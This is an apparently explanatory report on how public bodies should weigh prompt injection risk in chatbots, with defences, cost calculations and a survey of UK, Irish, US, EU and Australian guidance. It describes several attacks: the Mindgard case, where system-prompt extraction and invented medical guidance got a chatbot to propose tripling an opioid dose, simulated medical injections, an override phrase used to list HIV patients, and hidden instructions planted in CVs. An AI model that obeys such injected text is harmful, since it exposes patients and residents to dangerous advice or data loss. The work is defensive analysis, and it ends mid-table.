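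Because G doesn't receive the question, it can also approve an answer that fits the subject but not the question. For example, it could approve "once a year" because that is a sensible reply about tax returns, even if the user had asked how often to shower. G also can't reliably distinguish a true statement on the subject from its opposite. A certified council chatbot would be very unlikely to produce a given piece of Python, but it might still give a resident the false information that the brown-bin service is free. The method also needs L's exact probabilities, which not every supplier provides.

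Other certificates give weaker guarantees against attackers than domain certification does. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) studies statistical guarantees that assume future inputs resemble those used for calibration, and a determined attacker will choose inputs that don't. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives a high-confidence limit on risk as measured by a guardrail model, so the limit doesn't cover the guardrail's errors. Still, I would be surprised if a council accepted domain certification's refusal rate for questions about bins.

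### Limiting what a successful attack can do

For a chatbot with tools, David C advises imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. If one successful attack is enough to copy a whole customer database, a filter that cuts the number of successes from 1,000 to 50 makes almost no difference.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss the example of a customer-service chatbot for a furniture shop. It answers questions about opening hours and furniture, and it can file returns, schedule installations and cancel orders. In a poor implementation, the return tool accepts any order number, and only the chatbot's instructions restrict it to the customer's own orders. A customer who overrides those instructions can file a return on someone else's order.

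The repair is a check in ordinary code. The customer signs in, and the software attaches that identity to every request the model makes. When the model requests order 4182, the code looks up who owns it and returns nothing if it belongs to someone else. However many times the customer gets the model to request the order, the result is the same, because the code doesn't interpret the conversation. Hardy's remedy for the compiler worked on the same principle.

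Security engineers call the general principle least privilege, meaning that each part of a system gets only the access its job requires. David C quotes a version for language models from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The shop's chatbot can then do to an order only what the customer could already do on the website.

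As well as checking ownership, the code should calculate the refund and apply the time limit for returns, and the model should only pass on the request. If the model chooses the amount, a customer can talk it into a generous refund even on a sofa they own. These checks can have bugs, as Meta's missing check on email addresses showed, but a programmer can fix such a bug for every possible wording at once, which nobody can do for the model.

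Asking for confirmation before an action adds some protection. The website might show the order and the refund, in text that the code generates, and wait for the customer to press a button. This helps a customer who has pasted in a fraudster's text or whom the model has misunderstood. It doesn't stop a customer who is attacking on purpose, because they will press the button. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired or annoyed people stop reading such requests, so an operator should use them only for actions that matter.

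None of this prevents the chatbot from writing something foolish. The paper calls this a "screenshot attack" and describes keeping the chatbot on topic as the furniture shop's largest problem. It proposes a topic classifier, as well as designs that restrict what the model can write or read.

In the *action-selector* design, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a link to the last order or to the password page. The worst a visitor can do is trigger the wrong action. Since the model writes nothing that the visitor sees, it can't produce a limerick or a false promise. But the shop has to anticipate every honest request, and customers lose most of the benefit of conversing with a chatbot.

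*Context minimisation* keeps more of the conversation. A customer asks for a quote on a car and adds a plea for an enormous discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the system then deletes the customer's message. The model writes its reply from the query and the results, without the plea. An attacker might still hide an instruction in the query, so in a similar medical example Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer fixed fields with no free text.

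A chatbot that answers questions about medicines could go further and display only passages from the official leaflet. Every sentence would then be genuine, although a visitor might still manipulate the search so that it leaves out a warning. The same design would suit the council quite well. Visitors couldn't make the chatbot write Python code, and the worst screenshot would show a misleading selection of the council's own sentences. Residents would get stiffer answers, which would sometimes be much longer than necessary.

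### What an attacker can still do

Suppose the council keeps free-form answers and adopts all the other defences. The visitor with the double request still gets the bin rebooked, because the account and the bin are the visitor's own. That visitor probably doesn't get the Python, but another who disguises the request better eventually will, or will get a rude poem or a confident answer to a legal question. The council pays for these wasted answers, up to whatever cap it has set. A resident who pastes in a fraudster's text can still expose personal details, unless the chat window also blocks links and images from unknown sites. Somebody may also find a mistake in the code that checks account ownership.

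A long record of failed attacks does not rule out a successful one. Willison (2026) discussed an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts. He agreed that newer models are much harder to attack, but said that 6,000 failures give no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. Even if all future attackers were like the past ones, 6,000 independent failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.05%, at 95% confidence. Willison still advises against deploying any system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

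## Which uses can tolerate the remaining risk

The NCSC's test for a chatbot is a single sentence from David C: if a system can't safely absorb the risk that its defences leave, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". The sentence gives no threshold, so two sensible risk owners could apply it to the same chatbot and disagree. It is easier to use if the operator assumes that an attack has already succeeded and asks what follows:

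- What can the chatbot read?
- What can it change or send?
- Who sees the output, and might they act on it?
- Can anyone undo the damage?
- Would anyone notice?

The list omits the attack success rate because a leaked medical record can't be made private again, however rarely attacks succeed. The rate still matters when estimating the overall risk, since it affects how often the operator will face the consequences.

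The last question is easy to neglect because the answer depends more on the operator's staff than on the software. Meta disabled its support tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it identified the Instagram takeovers. But by then strangers had been able to take over accounts for 44 days, according to the dates in Gizmodo's *Meta says thousands of Instagram accounts were breached*. Word of the method began to spread on Telegram the same day Meta found out, according to Krebs on Security (2026), so the takeovers might have continued for longer if the thieves had kept the method secret.

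### Grading the uses

The table applies the five questions to six uses of a public chatbot. The verdicts depend on the operator having the defences described earlier, including code that checks who owns a record.

| Use | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from published pages | Tolerable | Unpublished documents among the pages, or questions where one wrong answer could do serious harm |
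| Help with a form | Tolerable if the applicant checks and submits the form | The chatbot submits the form itself |
| The user's own record after login | Tolerable if the chatbot has no way to send data elsewhere | A new way out, such as links, images or email |
| Health or legal advice | General information is tolerable, but advice on a person's own case is not | A professional checks the advice before the person acts on it |
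| Payments or changes to records | Tolerable for small, reversible changes that the user could already make on the website | The change is large or permanent, or affects someone else |
| Access to many people's records | Not tolerable | The code cuts the access down to the visitor's own records |

The best argument against the first verdict is that a search box could show residents the same pages without the risk that someone makes it write a limerick. Stanley and Lettie note that researchers had trouble showing that older chatbots, which matched questions to prepared answers, were any better than a list of frequently asked questions. A language model should do better than those chatbots because it can combine several pages to answer a resident's specific question, but the operator ought to check that it does. Stanley and Lettie suggest using replies that staff have approved in advance for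 specific high-stakes questions and letting the model answer the rest. If a resident asks where to vote, the council's chatbot can return the official answer, which nobody can alter by manipulating the model because the model doesn't write it.

When a chatbot helps with a form, nothing happens until the applicant submits it. Applicants may still sign things they haven't checked, and may have to answer for a false statement the chatbot drafted. This is a serious problem with careless form-filling software, but it comes more from the model's ordinary mistakes than from attacks, since visitors who manipulate the assistant mostly spoil their own applications. There would be a separate risk if the council used an LLM to sort applications. David C gives the example of a CV with hidden instructions for a recruiter's LLM to approve the candidate. A free-text answer on the form could contain similar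 instructions, whether or not a chatbot had helped to write it.

Willison devised a check that is useful when a chatbot can access a signed-in user's own record. *Agentic AI and Security* repeats it, warning of an attack whenever a system combines access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Once residents can sign in, the council's chatbot has the sensitive data by design, and a resident who pastes in a fraudster's text supplies the untrusted content. That leaves the council to cut off external communication, but it can easily miss a channel. For example, an operator that blocks images but later offers to email transcripts has opened a new one.

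### Health advice and prescriptions

Health is the hardest use to grade, as a dispute in Utah shows. In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system, supplied by the New York start-up Doctronic, renew routine prescriptions autonomously. That same month the security company Mindgard attacked Doctronic's public chatbot. According to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), the researchers extracted parts of the system prompt, learned that the model's knowledge stopped in June 2024, and then gave it invented guidance, dated later, from a made-up medical authority. The chatbot said it would triple the standard dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. Aaron Portnoy of Mindgard told Axios (*Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, 2026) that such targets were among the easiest of Portnoy's career.

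Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, replied that a chatbot's text "doesn't authorize a prescription". He said the system in the Utah pilot takes the drug from the patient's medical records and can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed. It covers a fixed list of 190 drugs, which excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin, and it can't change a dose. Anomalous behaviour is referred to a doctor. If that description is right, ordinary code would reject the tripled dose, whatever the model had written. Mindgard had not tested the pilot system, and its founder said he could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed, so the case for the pilot's safety relies largely on statements from Doctronic and the state.

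The renewal system may therefore be safer against injection than a chatbot that only talks about medicine, even though it does more. Code can check a renewal against a list, but no list covers everything a chatbot might tell someone about their symptoms.

Mindgard's researchers knew that the medical guidance was false because they had invented it. An honest patient is at risk from manipulated advice only if somebody else interferes. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated that interference in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* by altering a patient's message on its way to the model. In some runs they added fabricated research in favour of a dangerous drug. Across 12 scenarios and three small commercial models, 102 of 108 altered conversations ended in an unsafe or contraindicated recommendation, compared with 4 of 108 unaltered ones.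 They then simulated malicious code in the patient's browser against three leading models of late 2025. The models recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 attempts.

Lee and colleagues provide good evidence that these models accepted invented research far too easily. There is less evidence that injection adds much to the danger a patient with a compromised browser already faces, because an attacker who controls the browser could change the answer on the screen without fooling any model. The second experiment also used one scenario and only five attempts per model.

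Whether chatbots should give personal medical advice therefore depends mostly on the errors the model makes without being attacked and on who catches them. Legal advice is similar. A tenant who gets the wrong deadline for an appeal may lose a home, whether or not anyone attacked the chatbot. The strongest argument for allowing these uses is that many people have no professional to ask. Dr Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, cites about 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US from people not taking their medication. He acknowledges that much of this is due to cost, and the figure doesn't show how many of those deaths a chatbot would prevent. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argues that software should not refill prescriptions autonomously at all, because it is not a licensed professional.

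### Changing records and reading other people's

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the cyber security agencies of Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In one of their scenarios, an insider makes two requests at once, like the council visitor who asked for a bin collection and a Python program in the same message. The insider asks an agent to install a security patch on the company's devices and to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete logs and nothing checks whether the insider is allowed to request that.

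Rebooking a missed bin collection is low-risk because, at worst, a lorry makes a wasted trip. Changing the bank account that receives somebody's housing benefit is riskier, because the money may be gone before the tenant finds out, and the tenant may have no other way to pay the rent. Even a reversible change can be undone only if somebody notices it in time. Meta could give people back their Instagram accounts, but it couldn't undo the exposure of their private messages to an intruder. The operator can partly address these problems by notifying the account holder of every change, through an address that the chatbot can't alter.

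A public chatbot that can read many people's records does badly on all five questions. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a user who tells a hospital's system to disregard its instructions and list every patient with HIV. The patients take no part in the conversation, nobody can undo the disclosure, and the system may not distinguish it from an ordinary answer. The best argument for allowing such access is that direct attacks almost never succeed against the newest models, but judging that argument requires numbers.

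### The same 50 attacks at three prices

In the filtering example, 50 attacks in a million conversations got past the filter. Suppose all 50 succeed. The costs below are invented, but they are the same for each design. A nonsensical or out-of-scope answer costs the council £20, mostly in staff time. If a customer pastes in a fraudster's text and loses personal details, putting it right costs £2,000. If a thief gets into the full set of records and copies 50,000 of them, the cost is £50 per record, or £2.5 million.

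| Design | What the 50 successes do | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Public information only | 50 pieces of nonsense | £1,000 |
| The user's own data | 45 pieces of nonsense and 5 customers' details lost | £10,900 |
| Anyone's data | 48 pieces of nonsense and 2 thefts of records | £5,000,960 |

Suppose also that each honest conversation saves the council £1 compared with a phone call. The filter lets 989,010 honest messages through, so the benefit is about £989,000. Although the attack rate is the same in every row, this benefit easily exceeds the losses from the first two designs, while the third loses about £4 million.

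The council can use the same prices to decide how much filtering to pay for. If the chatbot has access only to public information and every unfiltered attack succeeds, the filter prevents 950 pieces of nonsense, which saves £19,000. It also turns away 9,990 honest users, at a cost of £9,990. The filter is therefore worth having when each piece of nonsense costs £20, but if each cost less than about £10.50, the council would do better without it.

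If the council replaces the filter with a model against which only 0.01% of direct attacks succeed, the rate OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, a thousand attacks will produce 0.1 successes on average. If one success in 25 is a theft of records, as in the table, the council should expect 0.004 thefts per million conversations, at a cost of £10,000. On this calculation, the benefit of a chatbot with access to everyone's records, nearly £1 million, far exceeds the cost.

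### Where the calculation goes wrong

The calculation treats each attack as a separate draw with the same small chance of success. That may be reasonable until somebody finds a wording that works reliably and posts it. After that, the average rate from a laboratory test no longer matters much, and the number of successes is closer to

people who copy the attack each day × days until the operator stops it.

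SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* reported that some of the criminals shared videos and instructions. Meta's upper bound of 20,225 accounts over 44 days is about 460 a day. The method worked reliably against accounts without two-factor authentication because the fault was in ordinary code, but a reliable prompt injection could spread the same way. Copying matters more when an attack steals accounts than when it makes a chatbot write limericks, because repeated limericks stop being news.

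Rare large losses cause a different problem, because their cost can be hard to estimate even years later. In February 2022 an official at the UK's Ministry of Defence sent an email that exposed the details of Afghans who had applied for resettlement. No AI was involved. Al-Monitor's *UK doesn't know how much massive Afghan data leak will cost* (2025) reported that the email held the details of about 18,700 people, and that the data appeared on Facebook the following year. The National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) gives the ministry's estimate of around £850 million to resettle the 7,355 people who became eligible as a direct result, or about £116,000 each. The potential cost of compensation claims is "unknown". The National Audit Office's *MoD does not know exact cost to date of Afghan data breach* adds that the ministry had not given the auditors enough evidence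 to be confident in its estimate.

The invented price of £50 a record would have been too low by a factor of hundreds, even if the ministry had to pay for every applicant. The operator also can't learn the right price from its own experience. If a system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a loss like this one, the expected loss is £850,000 a year, but the chance of getting through 20 years without such a loss is 98%. Almost every such operator would have a clean record and conclude that the risk was negligible. The expected loss is also a poor guide for a council that could not survive a loss of this size.

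Insurers normally cover large losses by pooling many independent risks. Chatbot risks are less independent because thousands of operators rent the same few models, and an attack that works on one chatbot may work on others. The insurer Chubb warns buyers that AI errors replicate across transactions and that losses may become more correlated. In The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon says the industry could bear a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, so operators should not assume that insurance will cover the worst case.

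Lost public trust has no agreed monetary value. The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a hypothetical attack in which criminals take over the AI agents in a tax system and trigger fraudulent refunds. It lists the lost revenue, the cost of audits and the loss of public trust, but an accountant could estimate only the first two. Leaving trust out of the calculation treats it as worth nothing, which is clearly wrong, but any figure the council chose would be a guess.

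One way round this is to ask how much damage to trust would change the verdict. With public information only, the invented benefit exceeds the loss by £988,000, and most risk owners would say that a few rude poems could not do that much harm to a council's standing. With everyone's records and the best available model, the surplus is about the same, but a single theft could plausibly do more damage to trust than that. The verdict in the table stands because the favourable result in the earlier calculation depends on a success rate that one published attack could invalidate, a price per record that could be far too low, and a value of zero for trust.

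### The case for keeping LLMs out

Some security experts would go further and keep language models away from anything important. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, says, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Engineers would not normally install a component in a public service if they knew it had a flaw they couldn't repair.

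David C's history of SQL injection supports this caution. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was a core part of many websites but few had dealt with the risk. Better defaults eventually made the attacks rare, after a decade of compromises and leaks. David C fears that organisations will repeat the pattern as they build generative AI into most applications. The outcome could be worse this time, because prompt injection lacks the complete fix that was available for SQL injection.

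A public body also has less justification than a shop for accepting this risk, because residents can't switch to another council and may have to give it information they would never give a retailer. The risk is harder to justify if the benefit is modest, as it was for many older chatbots. For repetitive work, the five countries' agencies advise organisations to consider alternatives to an AI agent, including getting rid of the task.

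### The case for tolerating the risk

The other side points out that every channel has some residual risk. The Afghan breach came from an email, and few people would conclude that ministries should give up email. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, Steve Wilson of the security company Exabeam says that defending AI agents is much like defending the people inside an organisation, who are also "prone to being manipulated".

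*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security, argues that people are much harder to fool than language models. A drive-through worker who gets an order for a burger and the contents of the cash drawer will laugh, or pause and ask the manager. A language model lacks the reflex to stop when something seems off. But human judgment can also fail badly. The same article describes a caller who posed as a police officer and talked fast-food managers into strip-searching their employees.

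The two sides disagree more about whether an operator can limit what a gullible system can do than about whether it is gullible. The Afghan case shows that a human channel can fail catastrophically, and that the damage came from access, because one person was able to email the details of 18,700 people. A chatbot has the same problem if it can retrieve 18,700 records, but not if it can retrieve only published pages. Even the drive-through article, which calls prompt injection unsolvable, recommends a narrowly trained ordering system that passes everything else to a manager.

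Refusing to use a chatbot also has drawbacks. Instagram's human support was notoriously poor when it introduced its assistant, and a security site quoted by Krebs on Security says that recovering a locked account could take weeks. Without a chatbot, some of a council's residents will wait on hold, give up, or act on something they half remember. It is fairer to compare a chatbot with the best alternative, which may be a better website, a simple form or more staff on the phones. Supporters sometimes compare it with nothing, which overstates the drawbacks of refusing. Doctronic's renewals involve a fixed list of drugs and existing prescriptions, so a form with tick boxes and the same checks in code might handle much of the process without an LLM.

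The case for keeping LLMs out is persuasive where one successful prompt injection could expose strangers' private information or cause permanent harm, because nothing reliably contains the flaw in those uses. The case is weak for a chatbot that answers questions from published pages. That chatbot has the same flaw, but a successful attacker gains very little, and a ban would deprive everyone of a possibly useful service to prevent some embarrassment.

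### Accepting a risk for other people

A risk owner manages the council's budget and reputation, but nobody at the council has the same authority over a resident's medical history, and the risk owner's signature on a form doesn't mean the resident has consented.

Public bodies have to impose some risks on people, since every record they hold could leak. Imposing a risk is easier to justify when the people at risk also benefit, when they can refuse the chatbot without losing the service, when the operator could put right any harm, and when someone with no stake in the project's success has examined the risk. The owners of the stolen Instagram accounts had almost none of these protections, and declining to use the assistant would not have helped them. They could have turned on two-factor authentication, but an operator can't reasonably justify accepting a risk by saying that the potential victims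 should have protected themselves.

Utah's pilot does better. Patients who use it may get their medicine sooner, and they already have a prescription from a clinician. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state also expects lighter workloads for clinicians, with no loss of safety or quality. The pilot is weaker on independence. Doctronic employs the doctors who review the system's work, and The Next Web (2026) questions whether a year-long trial can settle a matter of patient safety when the commerce department in charge of it also has a mandate to promote AI. The department may still decide well, but patients have reason to want a separate review by a body responsible for safety.

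### When an earlier acceptance no longer applies

A risk owner accepts the risk of a particular system, but chatbots tend to gain new abilities later. The council might launch with published pages only, add sign-in the next year so that residents can rebook a collection, and then let them email themselves a transcript. Each step is small and popular, but by the end the chatbot can read personal data, change records and send messages from the council's own address, while the only signed risk acceptance covers unwanted text such as limericks. Heaton makes the same point about the transcript feature that let a researcher send phishing emails. Sending a transcript is an action, not just a reply, and each action needs its own check.

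The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only when it goes live. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all of the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. The agencies recommend starting with little access, extending it in phases, and reducing it after failures.

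A decision to accept the remaining risk can also become outdated when nobody adds a tool. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a system can pass its tests and later get worse because the supplier updates the model, or because somebody edits the prompt or the documents it draws on. This can happen without any change to the operator's own code. NCSC-IE gives the example of Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association suspended in 2023 after a move to generative AI led to harmful answers about dieting. NCSC-IE attributes the failure to too little testing and risk assessment after the update. No attacker was involved and the chatbot's purpose stayed the same, but different software was writing its answers, which changed the risk.

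The council can guard against this by recording which model and version, documents, tools, and users the acceptance covers. A new model version would require repeating the tests. A new tool or source of personal data would also require answering the five questions again, and the head of digital services would have to decide again before residents could use it.

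## What official guidance asks of public bodies

None of the official documents in the table below sets a maximum acceptable attack success rate for a public chatbot. Nearly all of them leave the organisation that builds or runs the system to decide how much risk is acceptable. They differ more in what the organisation must do before deciding, and in whether a particular person must accept the remaining risk.

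### The UK playbook's rule on chatbots

The most direct advice comes from the *AI Playbook* (UK Government, 2025), which replaced the government's 2024 Generative AI Framework in February 2025. It tells public bodies to keep LLM chatbots off their public sites unless direct prompt injection poses a risk that is "acceptable under the specific use case". This identifies the right attack and makes avoidance the default, but it doesn't explain what makes the risk acceptable or who decides.

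The playbook applies the rule to a chatbot much like the council's, which is instructed to answer only questions about one public service. It suggests adding protective instructions to the user's message, filtering for likely attacks and choosing a more robust model, but warns that none of these can guarantee that an attack will fail. It rates the likelihood of an attack as "high". It rates the impact as "low" if a bad answer reaches one user and has little effect, and "high" if the answer causes actual harm. For example, a user who has been tricked into pasting in an unsafe prompt might ask how to pay a bill and get a link to a fraudulent payment site.

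These ratings follow a method from OWASP. When likelihood is high, low impact makes the risk medium and high impact makes it critical. The same chatbot can therefore be rated a medium or a critical risk, depending on how much harm the operator thinks a bad answer could do.

The UK Government considers a chatbot far less risky if it has a limited function or a restricted number of users. Limiting the function reduces what an attacker can gain while the limit stays in place. Restricting the number of users mostly delays the risk, since a service meant for every resident must eventually open to all of them.

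The playbook is stricter about actions. A generative AI response must not automatically lead to "destructive or irreversible actions, such as sending emails or modifying records", and a human must be present to review them. Rebooking a missed bin collection modifies a record, although the council can easily reverse it. It is unclear whether the rule covers that case, or whether a resident who presses a confirmation button counts as the human reviewer. If the reviewer has to be a council employee, the chatbot saves much less work.

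The guidance also includes a general test, that public bodies should undertake AI projects only if the potential benefits outweigh the risks. On its own, this test gives weak protection to people who bear the risk without getting the benefit. The hypothetical chatbot in the previous section, which had access to everyone's records, passed a similar test because the calculation added everyone's gains and losses together.

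The playbook is guidance, though it repeats some duties that bind departments. The UK Government still listed the playbook's principles on its AI Knowledge Hub in July 2026. Ministers have also cited the playbook's predecessor as evidence that they had dealt with prompt injection. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Willison's *prompt injection*, Lord Vallance told Lord Clement-Jones that the risks "have been assessed as part of this framework". A general assessment of prompt injection can't cover a chatbot that a department builds a year later with its own documents and tools.

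### The cyber security code and the European standard

Ten days before the playbook, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) issued its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) for organisations that make or run AI systems. In the Code, "shall" marks a requirement for following the Code, not a legal requirement. To follow it, an operator must document the problem it wants to solve and the security risks before deciding to create a system, and must test the system before deployment. It should also use independent security testers.

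Under provision 3.1.3, operators choose their controls by weighing several considerations, including cost, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Provision 3.4 adds that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after operators apply controls. DSIT therefore acknowledges that some risk will remain and lets the operator decide how much to accept. Neither provision requires operators to write down their risk tolerance, so a council could easily decide its tolerance only after seeing the test results.

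The guidance also says that if a developer can't resolve a security threat, it has to tell the operator, and the operator has to tell the users. Nobody can fully resolve prompt injection, so this applies to every LLM chatbot. The notice should describe the risks, the potential impacts and what users can do about them. A line under the chat box saying that answers may contain mistakes would not do this. A warning never to paste in text from a stranger who promises a discount would come closer and be more useful to residents.

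However, the duty to warn covers only users. The Code has a separate category of "affected entities" for people who may never use the system. In the European version, developers and operators should support those people during and after a security incident, but don't have to tell them about an unresolved threat beforehand. A resident who has never used the chatbot, but whose records it can retrieve, would find out about the risk after an incident.

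DSIT also commissioned the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, by Sotiropoulos, whose worked examples include a council chatbot that advises on and handles planning applications. The guide rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk when a chatbot is used for recruitment and a low risk when it summarises internal documents. It recommends a scoring system based on impact, likelihood and the organisation's tolerance, but gives no score at which a project should stop.

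Its most practical suggestion is that an operator list every system the chatbot connects to, with the permissions it has there, and ask a security specialist what harm the chatbot could do with them. The assessment should cover everything the chatbot could do in any state, including using its connections in the wrong order, and not only what its designers expect. This is close to David C's advice to imagine an attacker with direct access to the tools.

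The guide is less strict than the playbook about letting chatbots take actions. In one example, a chatbot schedules appointments on its own and a person can cancel them afterwards, because the impact is low to moderate. Staff have to approve an action in advance only when it carries high reputational or legal risk, so the council could let its chatbot rebook the bin collection. In the guide, Sotiropoulos also overstates what input validation can do by recommending it "to prevent prompt injection attacks". Validation can stop some attacks, but an operator who took that phrase literally might think there was no remaining risk to accept.

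The Code became the basis of an international standard. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2025) published it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, with 13 principles. A full European Standard, EN 304 223, followed in December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported in January 2026 that the UK would soon update its Code to match.

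ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) has the same provisions on risk tolerance and remaining risk as the Code. The standard names only indirect prompt injection, and only in its introduction, but one provision describes the direct kind. Under it, developers should evaluate a model's outputs to ensure that they don't give users "unintended influence over the system". No developer can ensure that for a current language model, but an operator can reasonably ask its supplier how hard it tried to prevent such influence.

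A standard doesn't become law when a national body adopts it. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (EVS, 2025), the Estonian standards body's entry for the standard, lists no related directive or regulation. A council could still make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. The supplier would then have to follow the process, but if the council wanted a particular level of resistance to attack, the contract would also need a separate test.

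### Secure by Design and transparency records

UK departments have firmer duties under Secure by Design, the government's principles for building security into a digital service from the start. The playbook says that AI services "must" comply with these principles. Government Security Group's *Artificial Intelligence*, updated in July 2025, is slightly softer, saying that government AI must be secure and resilient but "should" comply with the principles. Secure by Design matters here mainly because it asks for senior risk owners who are accountable for a service's security risks. The playbook's rule on chatbots doesn't name anyone in that role, but Secure by Design doesn't say how much risk the owner should accept.

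Central government departments, and some of the separate public bodies attached to them, must also publish information about algorithmic tools that deal directly with the public. They do this through the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template that covers what a tool does, who is responsible for it, and its risks and mitigations. Councils are encouraged to use it but don't have to. The playbook also tells public bodies to label automated replies, for instance with a line saying that an AI chatbot wrote the response.

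A transparency record gives outsiders something to check, unlike a private decision about "corporate risk tolerance". It does not amount to approval, and a department can accurately complete one for a chatbot that should never have gone live.

Later government guidance is vaguer about responsibility. *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, places it with "us, as creators and consumers of generative AI systems", which could mean the model's maker, the department, or even the person using the chatbot. Its more useful point, about testing, is that safeguards rarely transfer fully from one model version or supplier to another.

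### Ireland's readiness criteria

Ireland's guidelines are based on the European standard but are more specific about the decision to use AI. NCSC-IE's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) asks public bodies whether each use has a nominated accountable owner, whether they have formally recorded the decision to proceed with AI, and whether they require formal approval before development starts. Public bodies also need clear readiness criteria before testing begins.

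A council might decide before testing that its chatbot can't launch if any tester obtains another resident's record or gets the chatbot to send a message to an address the tester chooses. It might also decide to tolerate up to 20 out-of-scope answers in 1,000 attempts. If the testers then get 45, the council has to fix the chatbot or openly change its limit. Without a limit set beforehand, a team with a launch date would be tempted to decide that 45 was acceptable.

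The guidelines are advisory. NCSC-IE states that they are not "operational approval or risk acceptance" and that organisations "remain solely responsible for their own decisions". The disclaimer is fair, because NCSC-IE hasn't examined any particular chatbot. But it means that a small public body can follow every recommendation and still have no outside opinion on whether the remaining risk is too high.

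### The United States

Federal agencies have a binding rule, but it may not cover an ordinary information chatbot. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before deployment, monitor it afterwards and complete an impact assessment in which somebody accepts the risk. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing.

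These rules would clearly cover a chatbot that decides benefit claims, but probably not one that explains how to apply, even if a manipulated answer could mislead someone. The memorandum sorts systems by the importance of their decisions, and doesn't single out prompt injection or set a limit on successful attacks. Its main advantage over the UK documents is the recorded acceptance of risk for each high-impact use.

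The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplies the technical vocabulary. Its 2025 report on adversarial machine learning covers direct and indirect attacks on language models and the limits of the known defences. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023 is voluntary and explicitly does not prescribe a risk tolerance. Under the framework, tolerance depends on the organisation, the use, and any laws or norms that apply.

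State and local governments are in a position closer to the council's. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit whose advice is not binding, calls prompt injection a probable growing threat and advises them to establish an acceptable use policy for generative AI. Such a policy can stop an employee from connecting a chatbot to the wrong database. It does little about direct injection on a public website, where the attacker is not an employee and can't be disciplined for breaking the policy.

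### The European Union and Australia

The EU's AI Act is law, and two of its articles are relevant to public chatbots. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. It covers simple information chatbots as well as more powerful ones. Knowing this may make residents more cautious, but the article doesn't require anyone to explain that a stranger's text can manipulate the chatbot.

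Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity only of high-risk systems, such as those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. These systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour, including through inputs designed to make the model err. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but its wording is broad enough to cover it. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as assessing benefits.

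The Act also comes closer than the other documents to a legal test for residual risk. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must reduce its risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical limit, and the provider normally makes the judgment and signs the declaration that the system complies. ETSI notes that an operator can become a provider by changing a system. An Irish council that adapts a model to help decide who gets a grant should therefore find out whether it has taken on the provider's duties.

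The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) names prompt injection in its general advice on using AI, but that advice doesn't set a rule for launching public chatbots. Later advice from Australia and its partners is to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is more helpful to a risk owner because it limits what the agents are used for and doesn't depend on a test score.

| Document | Does it bind? | Does it name prompt injection? | Does it set a threshold? | Who accepts the risk? |
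|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK *AI Playbook* | It is guidance, but repeats some binding duties | Yes, including direct injection by public chatbot users | No | The public body; the chatbot rule names no signatory |
| DSIT's Code and ETSI's standard | No, unless a contract or law requires them | Indirect injection, in the introduction | No | The operator |
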